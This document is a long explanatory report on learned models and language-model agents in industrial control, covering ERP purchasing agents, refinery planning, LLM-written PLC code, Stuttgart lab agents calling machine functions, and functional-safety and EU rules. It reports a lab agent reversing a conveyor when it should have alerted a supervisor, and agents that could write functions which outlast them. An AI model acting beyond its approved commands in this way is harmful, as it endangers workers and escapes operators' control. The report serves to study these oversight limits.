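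*Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes a much smaller trial in which machine learning made decisions closer to the machinery. At a factory that makes parts for lift doors, a learned scheduler divided work between two production lines and ordered the operations of assembly robots. Under the existing rules, one line was idle about a third of the time, while the learned scheduler kept both busy at least 98% of the time. The order contained only five workpieces, so the trial shows that the connection to the equipment worked but gives little evidence of how the scheduler would perform over a month.

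### Quality and maintenance decisions

A quality release lets a production lot move to the next step or the customer, and a hold stops it. GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant trained a system called Atlas on millions of old wafer scans to classify defects and trace them to a production step. Human reviewers had not classified scans with five or fewer defects, because those wafers passed inspection. Atlas examines every scan with at least one defect, so it can find a recurring fault before any wafer fails. IndustryWeek reports that the latest version reduced scrap by 20%. Atlas recommends fixes and informs quality managers, but the article doesn't describe it releasing or scrapping lots.

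The company also planned to test an assistant for maintenance technicians, trained on five years of error logs. A technician enters the machine's model and error code, and the assistant returns the most likely cause and fix. The assistant makes recommendations to a skilled person, although a new technician may not know enough to reject a wrong one.

UA.News' *AI-агенти в ERP*, a Ukrainian article based on the experience of the ERP supplier IT-Enterprise, describes a similar division of work between software and people. Software predicts breakdowns from sensor readings and proposes production plans, while engineers write the repair orders and planners check and approve the plans.

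An engineer stays there because a maintenance order also affects production. If a model orders a four-hour inspection of one of a plant's three identical machines, the plant loses a third of its capacity at that step for half a shift. Scheduling software would then move jobs to the other two machines without anyone deciding that it should.

### Forecasts that place orders

ERP systems have long been able to reorder stock automatically. The usual rule places an order when the stock falls to

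reorder point = expected daily use × delivery time in days + safety stock

If a plant uses 40 drums of solvent a day, delivery takes five days and the safety stock is 60 drums, the reorder point is 260. With 300 drums in stock, the plant doesn't need to order yet. If a learned model then forecasts that use will rise to 50 drums a day, the reorder point becomes 310 and the software orders more solvent that day. The forecast triggers a purchase even though nobody has approved the forecast or changed the rule.

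Whether that command reaches the supplier depends on the type of document the software creates. A purchase requisition is an internal request that a buyer must turn into an order. A purchase order goes to the supplier and, once accepted, usually commits the company to pay. Companies commonly approve small, routine orders automatically and send larger ones to a manager. A sensible limit also covers the total per day and per supplier, because with only a limit of $10,000 per order, software could still spend $90,000 in a day by placing ten orders of $9,000.

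### What business-software agents may complete

Large ERP suppliers now advertise agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks. TechTarget's *How agentic AI can transform ERP for your business* reports that SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and Workday all distinguish a copilot, which suggests a step and waits, from an agent, which makes decisions and carries them out with little human input. In the terms used here, a copilot recommends and an agent has write authority. Analysts told TechTarget that progress had been more gradual than the advertising suggested.

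The documented agents mostly handle paperwork around a transaction. SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026) describes a Danish wholesaler that sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year. About 60% of the confirmations come back as unstructured documents, such as PDFs. Several agents read each one, compare it with the order and update the company's records almost immediately, while procurement officers handle the complex cases. The agents can therefore change records on their own, including those used to tell customers when their goods will arrive. The company has already decided to buy the goods by then, because it has sent the order.

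Such an update would have a larger effect in a factory. If a supplier's document changed a delivery date from Monday to Thursday, scheduling software might postpone every job that needed the part. A supplier could then delay production by sending a false or garbled confirmation, even without an account on the factory's systems.

Agents are more tightly restricted when they handle payments. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, has an agent that checks invoices and groups them for payment. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, the agent prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, in 14 batches, in its first five weeks in production. The money moves only after a person or a separate system approves the release. If an automatic rule gives the approval, a payment can go through with no human involved. A person who approves a batch releases an average of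 about 170 payments at once, worth $1.4 million in total.

Negotiation agents may go further. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents already negotiate terms and close deals, leaving companies to work out how much authority to give them. That authority is the most important thing to establish when assessing these products, because ERP systems generally let each customer set its own approval limits, so the same agent may only advise in one company and buy in another. A supplier's announcement can't show how much authority an agent has in a particular company. An auditor would need the customer's approval rules and a list of completed transactions with no human name on them.

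### How a refinery's plan reaches the operators

Refineries plan with a large set of linear equations called a linear programme. It contains the prices of crude oils and products, the yields of each unit and the limits on its capacity, and a solver finds the most profitable combination. The company uses the result to decide which crudes to buy and how hard to run each unit.

A refinery that can process 10,000 tonnes of crude a day might choose between a light crude that earns $30 a tonne and a heavy one that earns $40. The heavy crude sends 40% of its weight to the catalytic cracker, the light one 20%, and the cracker can take 3,000 tonnes a day. If *L* and *H* are the daily tonnes of each, the programme maximises

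30*L* + 40*H*

subject to

*L* + *H* ≤ 10,000 and 0.2*L* + 0.4*H* ≤ 3,000

The best plan is 5,000 tonnes of each crude, which earns $350,000 a day. Heavy crude is worth more per tonne, but using more of it would overload the cracker.

A learned model could estimate the yields in this calculation from operating data. If it estimated that 45% of the heavy crude goes to the cracker, instead of 40%, the best plan would become 6,000 tonnes of light crude and 4,000 of heavy. This would shift 1,000 tonnes a day of purchases from one crude to the other and change the flow through every unit downstream.

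The plan passes through several people before it affects the valves. Planners give monthly or weekly targets to schedulers, whose instructions reach the operators through the shift supervisors, as with the diesel order. Any of them can object if the plan would flood a column. They are much less likely to notice a plan that is feasible but unprofitable, because an operator cannot check the yield of a crude the company bought six weeks ago.

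### When a plan becomes a command

The test that showed the camera network's authority over the reject gate also works at these levels. A model has authority if changing its output alone changes something physical without a new decision by a person. Run-to-run corrections clearly pass, since a different correction makes the machine run for 44 seconds instead of 45. They belong with closed-loop setpoint writes, even though they take effect only once per batch. Micron's dispatching weights also pass, because changing them changes which wafers the fab processes first.

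The lift-parts scheduler also passes because it sets the order of robots' operations. Atlas and the maintenance assistant remain advisory as long as people decide what to do with their findings. Lemvigh‑Müller's agents write to records, and their physical effect depends on which other programs read those records.

The test is harder to apply when people are involved. A warehouse worker told to fetch pallet 17 could refuse, but his job is to carry out the instruction, and he seldom knows why the software chose that pallet, so calling him a human in the loop would overstate his role. The term fits better for a planner who can see the alternatives, has time to compare them and sometimes rejects the software's choice. A company's records can show whether its planners review the schedules they approve, because a planner who has accepted every schedule for a year has probably stopped reviewing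 them.

The clamps at lower levels still apply, so an order for more diesel can't raise the furnace's setpoint past its limit. But these clamps only keep the equipment operating safely. They don't stop a controller from heating oil for a product nobody ordered, or a machine from processing the wrong wafers. Catching such errors requires limits at the level where the software makes the decision, such as a maximum order value, a cap on how much a recipe may change in a week, or a period before production when the schedule can't change without a planner's consent.

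## Language models that write control programs or call machine functions

The limits on a model's writes are themselves program code or configuration. Language models can now draft such code for PLCs, and in laboratories they have also chosen which machine function to run next. In the first use, the model drafts a control program at design time, and engineers test it and load it into the controller. In the second, the model stays connected to the plant at run time and picks from a list of functions that engineers have already programmed, such as starting a conveyor.

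Both routes are hard to place on the level diagram. A model that drafts control code may run on a cloud server with no connection to any valve, yet its code may run at Level 1. A run-time agent may plan a whole job at Level 3 and start a motor a few seconds later.

### Programs that compile but do the wrong thing

Engineers write many PLC programs in Structured Text, a standard language that looks much like ordinary computer code. A compiler translates the text into instructions for the controller and rejects anything that breaks the language's rules, but it can't check whether the program does what the engineer wanted.

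*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares how often PLC programs written by language models compile with how often they work correctly, using 301 tasks from public code and earlier benchmarks. Each task has a written requirement, a list of inputs and outputs, and a reference program that the language model never sees. The researchers gave the generated program and the reference the same inputs and compared every output after each PLC scan. Eight language models tried each task with four methods of generating code. Of the 9,632 attempts, 84% compiled but only 72% matched the reference on every scan, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled failed to match it.

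GPT-4o made a small mistake in programming a shift register, a row of memory bits whose values move along one place at each step. A PLC could use such a register to store a camera's inspection results for parts travelling towards a reject gate, with 1 for a faulty part. Suppose all four stored parts are faulty and a good one arrives. The register should change from 1111 to 0111. GPT-4o's program copied the new value into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, so the register changed to 0000. Three faulty parts would then pass the gate. Updating the places in reverse order, starting with the last, avoids the problem.

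In the test, a reset two scans later cleared both registers and the final outputs agreed, so a check of only the last scan would have passed the program. Such a check would also have missed 98 of the 157 failures the researchers examined in detail.

Those 157 programs came from five of the models, working directly from the requirement. A reviewer assigned each failure one main cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
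|---|---|
| Outputs updated wrongly | 27.4% |
| Arithmetic or boundary errors | 22.3% |
| Timing, or calling blocks in the wrong order | 15.9% |
| Resets and priorities | 9.6% |
| Lost or overwritten memory | 8.9% |
| Missed or false signal changes | 8.3% |
| Wrong starting values | 5.7% |
| Rounding | 1.9% |

The categories overlap somewhat, and a second annotator agreed with the reviewer on 33 of 40 sampled cases.

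When the models worked directly from the requirement, their success rate fell from 87% on tasks whose reference program had 20 lines or fewer to 49% on tasks whose reference program had more than 80. The typical reference program had 29 lines, whereas the program for a working production line can have thousands. Results also depended heavily on the model, with GPT-5.5 succeeding on 84% of the tasks and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 58%. Some of the eight models were already old when the researchers ran them in September 2026, so the average is a poor measure of the best models then available.

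Chen and colleagues raised the average from 75% to 83% with a method called CycleGen. The model first writes a set of tests, then writes five versions of the program without seeing those tests. If a version doesn't compile, the software returns it to the model for one repair. The software then runs the tests and keeps the version that does best. Generating more than five versions brought no further improvement. The same model writes the tests and the code, so if it misreads the requirement, both may contain the same mistake.

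All these programs ran on ordinary computers in simulated time and did not control any equipment. The median task had 15 scans, which a PLC with a 10 ms cycle completes in 0.15 seconds. Passing a task is therefore weak evidence that a program would work correctly over years of use.

### What formal verification adds

A test covers only the input sequences that somebody tried. Formal verification, which proof tools use to check a PLC's limits, can search for any sequence that would break a stated rule, such as "the fuel valve is never open while the air fan is off". But engineers have to write the rules, and a program that never opens the fuel valve would satisfy this one.

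Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, summarise the published results of several code-generating systems, including these three:

| System | Tasks | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | A manufacturing test installation | Successful programs, with compiler, grammar and formal checks | 72%, up from 47% |
| Agents4PLC | 16 easy and 7 medium tasks | Verifiable programs | 68% easy, 42.3% medium |
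| Spec2Control | 65 cases from 10 written descriptions of control | Correct connections in a diagram of control blocks | 98.6% |

The percentages aren't comparable because the tasks and definitions of success differ. Spec2Control's figure is per connection, so a diagram with 100 connections would have one or two wrong on average. Agents4PLC had only seven medium tasks, so solving one more or one fewer would change its rate by 14 percentage points. Chen and colleagues ran versions of LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC on their own tasks, but they left out the formal checks because the released material lacked suitable rules. Their results therefore don't show how much formal verification helps.

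*SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent with a strict gate on delivery, which lets it finish a job only when its program has passed a set of checks. Chen and colleagues tested this approach by rebuilding the agent with GPT-4o under a fixed budget. The gate accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct, but it also rejected 42 correct ones. About 8% of the accepted programs were faulty, compared with a 27% failure rate when GPT-4o worked without a gate. However, the gated system delivered far fewer programs, and it may have performed worse than the original.

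### What commercial assistants may change

Siemens sells an assistant called the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers. On 20 April, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported the agent's launch. According to Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent*, it writes and adapts PLC code, generates tests, fixes compiler errors, changes properties across many objects at once, and reads and writes the parameters of motor drives. Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks* reports that a trial version was already modifying projects by itself in 2025. Siemens claims that the agent makes work two to five times faster, with "up to 80% higher solution quality", but its product page doesn't explain how the company measured quality.

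The PLC program in a project affects the equipment only after a person or another program loads it into the controller. Siemens describes the agent's changes to projects in detail but doesn't say on the product page whether the agent can load a program, or who would have to approve that. Kersting and Benndorf list Siemens' earlier copilot among systems that can deploy code, but they don't describe the approval either. The public documents therefore don't establish what the agent may load by itself.

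The vendors are clearer about responsibility. Siemens writes that engineers are "reviewing output, rather than building from scratch". *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a post on the automation blog Antomatix, reports that Siemens doesn't guarantee correct code and tells engineers to check it. WAGO (2026), a German controller maker, includes a section on customers' "due diligence" in its PLC Agent manual and makes the installer or operator responsible for the system's safety. Such terms determine who is to blame for a bad program but don't prevent anyone from loading one. To add a technical barrier, a plant can deny the assistant's account permission to load programs.

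Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, state an explicit approval rule for their assistant, which has four levels of access: advice, code, compilation and deployment. The engineer asks for code, starts the compiler and confirms each deployment. They demonstrated the assistant on a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs. It had the machine's list of signals and their labels, but the researchers also had to explain where the disc magazines were and which way the belt moved. They haven't yet published success rates.

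### A program outlasts the model that wrote it

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for code that keeps a furnace's outlet setpoint between 345 and 355 °C. The model writes a program that limits the requested setpoint and then adds an operator's correction of up to 10 °C, so the setpoint can reach 365 °C. The program compiles and passes every test in which the correction is zero. Once the engineer loads it, the PLC runs it without the model and adds the correction after the limit a hundred times a second until someone loads a corrected version.

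Automatic mode, watchdogs and clamps protect the furnace from a connected model that writes bad setpoints, but they don't help with the faulty program, because the mistake is in the clamp itself and no outside software is left to disconnect. A list of accounts with write permission wouldn't show where the program's behaviour came from, just as it wouldn't for weights retrained at head office.

Faulty code can also go unnoticed for years if it runs only after a rare event such as a power cut, and engineers who reuse a block on ten furnaces copy its errors to all of them. But engineers have time to check a drafted program, which they don't have with a live command. They can read it, simulate it and compare it with the old version. Once loaded, the program follows the same instructions every day, whereas a connected language model may answer differently from one day to the next. The safety of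 using a language model to draft control programs depends mostly on how thoroughly people test the code before loading it, and on whether they keep the previous version ready.

### An agent with a list of functions

The most detailed documentation of the run-time approach comes from a series of experiments at the University of Stuttgart. For *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) connected language models to a modular production system in their laboratory, with conveyors, processing stations and vehicles that carry workpieces between them.

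A digital twin, a software representation that stays synchronised with the equipment, sits between the models and the machines. It turns raw signals into sentences in a log, such as "a sensor has detected a workpiece at the entrance". When a user enters a task or an event requires action, a manager agent writes a plan and gives the steps to operator agents. Each operator agent is a language model with written instructions for one part of the plant. It reads the recent events and replies with a reason and a command. Software then converts the command into a call to a PLC or a vehicle.

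The operator agent for one conveyor could choose from functions such as these:

| Function | Effect |
|---|---|
| `conveyor_belt_run(direction, duration)` | Runs the belt forward or backward for a set number of seconds |
| `conveyor_belt_stop()` | Stops the belt |
| `activate_material_holder()` | Holds the workpiece at the end of the belt |
| `release_workpiece_to_next_agent()` | Hands the workpiece to the next station |
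| `wait(duration)` | Pauses for a set number of seconds |
| `send_alert_to_human_supervisor(issue)` | Calls a person |

The researchers tested 100 situations. Written instructions covered half of them, and the agents had to improvise in the rest. Human evaluators judged 88% of GPT-4o's commands effective. The 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3 reached 87% after the team trained it further on the plant's event logs. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 53% without that training. The team used mostly invented test cases, and a person still had to approve the agents' decisions.

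Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis, brings together several of these experiments. In the earliest, an older OpenAI model planned production for 50 tasks that users had described in ordinary language, and 88% of its plans ran successfully. A later one used 100 cases and counted a command as correct only if it matched a reference answer. It compared each model before and after further training on pairs of events and correct commands:

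| Model | Routine, before | Exceptions, before | Routine, after | Exceptions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 87% | 50% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 53% | 3% | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 63% | 69% | 97% | 97% |
| Mistral | 34% | 19% | 61% | 9% |

GPT-4o scored 81% overall before training. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the test had about 68 routine cases and 32 exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors, and that GPT-4o handled 13 of the exceptions correctly. Xia recommends language-model agents for situations too varied to program in advance, and ordinary PLC logic for simple, repetitive work. But the exceptions are the closest thing in the test to unprogrammed situations, and GPT-4o got most of them wrong before training. Training fixed this for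 cases from the same laboratory system, but that is weaker evidence that the model could handle a fault nobody thought to include in the training data.

### Invalid commands and bad ones

The list of functions stops many invalid commands, because the software that receives an agent's reply looks for a matching function and finds none if the name is made up. Such mismatches are easy to create. In the conveyor agent's published instructions, the step-by-step procedure uses `activate_conveyor`, but the list of available actions has only `conveyor_belt_run`. A model that followed the procedure literally would send an invalid command.

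A command can be valid but still wrong for the situation. In one of Xia's test cases, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The model instead ordered the belt to run backwards for two seconds, with the explanation that this might clear a jam. The function existed and the values were acceptable, so checking the command against the list would not have blocked it. Reversing the belt could cause harm if a person's hand or a second workpiece were behind the first workpiece.

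To catch such a command, engineers have to attach conditions to each function, as they do for switching commands on pipelines and grids. The PLC could block a command to reverse the belt unless a sensor shows that the space behind is clear, and limit how long the belt runs so that an agent can't run it for an hour. It could also hold a workpiece until the next station signals that it is ready. In the Stuttgart experiments, people supervised the runs as the last check, and Xia concludes that operators must keep the ability to review and override.

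The list of functions also protects the plant only as long as the agent can't add to it. Xia describes a possible role for language models in generating new code while the system is running, when no existing function fits the task. An agent with that ability could both write a function and later call it, and the function might stay in the system after the agent was no longer in use.

### Keeping language models out of fast loops

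Xia and colleagues measured delays of 0.1 to 1 second with a model on their own server and 1 to 10 seconds with one in the cloud. A PLC with a 10 ms cycle completes between 10 and 1,000 cycles in that time. In their published event log, a workpiece crosses the conveyor in five seconds, so a slow answer from the cloud could arrive after the workpiece had reached the end. They therefore let the models decide only when the process could pause, or when new events wouldn't change the decision.

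Faster computers won't solve the separate problem of variable output. Engineers can set a language model to give the same answer to exactly the same text, but a plant rarely produces the same log twice, and a small difference in events may change the command. Even a model that passes all 100 representative test cases could have a true error rate of about 3%, which at one command a minute would mean about 43 wrong commands a day.

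Supporters of these agents can answer that the language model can choose the goal and the order of the steps and leave the timed work to ordinary controllers. On the conveyor, for example, the agent requests ten seconds of forward movement, and the PLC starts the motor, counts the time and stops the motor. If the agent then takes eight seconds to choose the next step, the workpiece waits in its holder.

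When a language model calls functions that a programmable logic controller (PLC) executes, the model's delays do little harm, provided that every function leaves the equipment in a safe condition when it ends. The model can still choose the wrong sequence of functions. If it sends a part to the oven before the glue has been applied, the part will be ruined however precisely the PLC controls the temperature. Language models therefore fit best where a step can wait, a mistake is easy to reverse and the PLC can check whether the step makes sense.

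### From laboratories to production

The Stuttgart results come from a laboratory plant and simulated cases, and the disc-sorting machine is a demonstration. Xia notes that none of the systems in the thesis has been assessed in safety-critical work without human review.

Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* describes a robot that Siemens is developing for its electronics factory in Erlangen. The robot would open cartons and remove reels of components. Cameras record the scene, and AI models determine which steps to take. The article doesn't specify which decisions a person would approve.

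None of these projects documents a production plant where a language-model agent's commands run without approval, though one could exist. Convincing evidence would include the records that show whether any model writes to a plant, a list of the functions the agent could call, and a log of the commands the controllers refused.

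## Safety systems kept separate from learned models

Clamps, watchdogs and lists of permitted functions usually run in the same control system that the learned model writes to, so a single fault or intruder may disable several at once. Plants with dangerous processes have further protections that act regardless of the ordinary controller's commands. ENEOS Materials, for example, kept its existing safety systems active while its model moved the valves.

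### Relief valves, interlocks and safety instrumented systems

The simplest of these protections is the mechanical relief valve. A spring holds it shut until the pressure beneath it overcomes the spring, and the valve then lets fluid out, often to a flare or a tank. A basic one has no software or network connection, so a wrong setpoint in the control system can't change the pressure at which it opens.

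A hard-wired interlock uses switches and relays. On the refinery furnace, a temperature switch could be part of the electrical circuit that holds a fuel shut-off valve open. If the oil gets too hot, the switch breaks the circuit and a spring closes the valve. A cut cable or a power failure also closes the valve, so these faults stop the furnace rather than leave it unprotected.

A safety instrumented system does the same job with its own sensors, logic computer and valves. Many have three thermometers and cut the fuel when any two read too high, so one faulty thermometer can't shut down the furnace by reading high or prevent a shutdown by reading low. Engineers call the shutdown a trip, and a situation that requires one a demand.

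Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2023) describes IEC 61508 as the basic standard for safety systems in all industries. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. If the ordinary control system doesn't meet the safety standard, IEC 61511 requires it to be separate and independent enough that its faults can't compromise the safety system.

For example, suppose the furnace's controller and its interlock share a thermometer that starts to read 30 °C low. The controller adds fuel until the reading returns to 350 °C, by which point the oil is at 380 °C. The interlock receives the same 350 °C reading and does nothing, so a single fault has both overheated the oil and disabled the protection against overheating.

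### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
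| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The probability depends on how often the plant tests the equipment, because a shut-off valve can stick open without anyone noticing. If it develops such a fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year, the fault stays hidden for about six months. The average probability of failure is then

0.02 faults a year × 0.5 years = 0.01

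or one in a hundred. Testing every two years would double it.

These figures cover random failures, such as a sticking valve. The standards also require measures against systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design and recur whenever the same conditions do. A learned model's errors are mostly of this kind. Three identical networks given the same readings will make the same mistake, so having them vote doesn't help the way it does with thermometers.

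### How a learned controller can change the risk

Suppose a dangerous demand arises on the furnace once in ten years and the interlock fails once in a hundred demands. The expected rate of unprotected events is

0.1 demands a year × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

or one in 1,000 years. If a learned controller then drives the oil to the trip temperature once a year, the rate becomes

1 demand a year × 0.01 = 0.01 a year

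or one in 100 years. Over a 30-year life, the chance of at least one such event rises from about 3% to 26%, although nobody has touched the interlock and it is as reliable as before. To get back to one in 1,000 years, the engineers would need an interlock that fails only once in 1,000 demands, or a controller that causes fewer of them.

Both calculations assume that the cause of the demand doesn't also make the interlock fail. If 5% of the original demands came from faults that also disabled the interlock, as the shared thermometer did, the overall probability of failure would be about 0.06 instead of 0.01. The unprotected event would then happen about once in 170 years instead of once in 1,000, so making the interlock independent would reduce the risk more than fitting a better valve.

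The multiplication also gives the wrong answer when demands are frequent. At one demand a week, it gives 0.52 unprotected events a year, or about one every two years, which is impossible if the interlock breaks only once in 50 years. The first demand after the interlock breaks would reveal the fault, so the true rate is closer to one event in 50 years. For functions that act more than once a year, IEC 61508 therefore rates the equipment by its dangerous failures per hour.

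A steadier controller could lower the demand rate, which is how often the safety interlock has to act, but IEC 61511 limits how far owners can rely on this. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, they can't assume that it fails dangerously less often than about once in eleven years (10⁻⁵ times an hour). So a supplier's claim that, with its model, the interlock will have to act only once in 50 years wouldn't justify fitting a weaker one.

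### What an interlock at 380 °C leaves out

Suppose the interlock cuts the fuel at 380 °C. The model in the earlier example, which may open the fuel valve to 50%, could hold the oil at about 375 °C without ever triggering the interlock.

At that setting the furnace burns 25% more fuel than at 40%. The hotter oil may spoil the separation in the column downstream, so the diesel fails its specification. It may also leave more coke, a hard carbon deposit, inside the tubes. Moving the valve constantly would wear out its actuator.

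When the interlock acts, it prevents overheating but stops production. If each trip stops the furnace for eight hours, the refinery loses 1,600 tonnes of throughput at 200 tonnes an hour. One trip a week would stop the furnace for 416 hours a year, or more than 17 days. Restarting is also hazardous, because unburnt gas can collect in the firebox and explode when staff relight the burners. Someone who controlled the model could therefore do considerable damage to the business even if every safety device worked as designed.

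### Functional-safety standards for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main international document on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It sorts AI by how closely it is involved in a safety function. The last column of the table below applies its usage levels to the furnace.

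| Usage level | Role of the AI | Furnace example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network decides when to cut the fuel |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without such decisions | A network diagnoses a failing thermometer |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system, with the same division | A language model drafts the trip logic |
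| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser changes how often the furnace trips |
| D | Outside it, and separated well enough to have no effect | A program analyses exported records |

The report gives a change in the demand rate as its example for Level C. Most of the controllers in refineries and chemical plants probably belong at that level, because they can bring a process to its trip point by mistake even though they have no connection to the safety system.

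A second scale describes how far existing methods can show that the technology is safe. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods of testing and verification. For Class III, according to TR 5469, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One product can span several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

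Except at Level D, the classification allows learning only during development, because a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. This restriction also applies to ordinary controllers at Level C. The cooling controller that researchers retrained every day in commercial buildings would not fit the scheme if its mistakes could place demands on a safety system.

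ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with three parts. They registered Part 1, on requirements, as a project on 6 May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance and, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, covers both AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 3 contains examples, and comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The specification's requirements would give assessors something definite to check a product against.

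### What a certificate would have to cover

TR 5469 notes that mature functional-safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. These statements don't rule out a certified safety function that contains a learned model, and a Class II network could in principle qualify with enough additional evidence.

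A supplier's claim to have certified "safety AI" could be true of a product with no learned model, because the agencies' broad definition of AI includes some safety instrumented systems that run ordinary programmed logic. The certificate might also cover only the processor and the software libraries, or a network that diagnoses faults but never decides whether to trip.

Convincing evidence would be a certificate that names the safety function, its integrity level and the network's part in the decision. It should also identify the exact version of the weights, because if the supplier later retrains the network, the assessor's tests no longer cover the model the plant runs.

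### Whether learned models belong in safety functions

The first argument for keeping learned models out of safety systems is that the events those systems must recognise are rare. Ten years of furnace readings, taken every minute, contain about 5.3 million examples. If the safety function is needed once in that time, the record contains only one incident of the kind it has to recognise. TR 5469 warns that machine learning can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions.

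Testing has the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 independent test demands without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000. The furnace would take 30,000 years to produce that many, so nearly all of them would have to come from a simulator, and errors in the simulator would weaken the result. A temperature switch is far easier to justify because engineers can understand its possible failures one by one.

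CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may not be reliable enough and can generate false information. The agencies don't apply that wording to every kind of learned model.

Supporters of using learned models in safety systems point to dangers that a simple instrument can't detect. A neural network analysing camera images might recognise a person reaching into a machine, or a small leak that no pressure gauge has registered. TR 5469 gives such new ways of reducing risk as the reason to consider AI in safety functions. Its control measures include a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. On the furnace, a network could control when the fuel is cut, while a fixed switch would cut it at 380 °C regardless of the network's output.

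This arrangement works only if the simple check can catch every dangerous mistake. If the 380 °C switch alone can keep the furnace safe, the switch is the safety function and the network isn't needed for safety. If the switch isn't enough, because some tubes can overheat while the outlet stays cool, then safety depends partly on the network, which must still be proven to work.

The safest compromise is to let a learned model add trips but never block one. The fixed interlock then protects against everything it did before, even if the network misses a danger. The drawback is false trips, which interrupt production and lead to risky restarts. The arrangement also has to stay as designed. If managers got used to the network's early warnings and raised the fixed limit from 380 to 390 °C to avoid stoppages, they would be relying on the network for protection between those temperatures, and would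 need evidence that it was reliable enough.

The case for keeping the network out of the required safety function is stronger for the furnace, where a thermometer and a switch can provide most of the protection. It is weaker for the person reaching into a machine if only the network can detect them, but a fence or a light curtain, which stops the machine when something breaks a beam, can often be used instead.

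### The EU's rules on safety components

Under European law, an AI system's intended purpose can make it high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil refining isn't listed, so this entry wouldn't cover a learned trip on the refinery furnace, although EU product rules might still bring it under the Act. The entry could cover a similar trip on a district-heating boiler.

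McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, reports that for the entry to apply, the organisation using the system must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same model would therefore be high-risk at a water company with that designation but not at one without it.

The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life, use training and test data of adequate quality, prepare technical documentation and have a quality-management system. The system must keep logs, come with instructions, allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The Act sets no failure probability comparable with an integrity level, so compliance with it wouldn't show that an interlock meets SIL 2. A trip that must happen within seconds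 can't wait for human approval, so oversight would presumably consist of testing, reviewing logs and being able to take the system out of service.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Machinery is now handled separately, and the European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

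Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If retraining a model doesn't count as a significant change, a private utility could install a neural network in November 2027 and replace its weights for years without having to comply.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, provided those purposes are unrelated to safety. A system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

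The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on the draft guidelines, shows how hard it is to decide which systems are high-risk. An AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, but predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline is not, because separate safety systems keep working. A program that detects anomalies on an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it only gives an operator more information to check, and in practice the same alarm could do both. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

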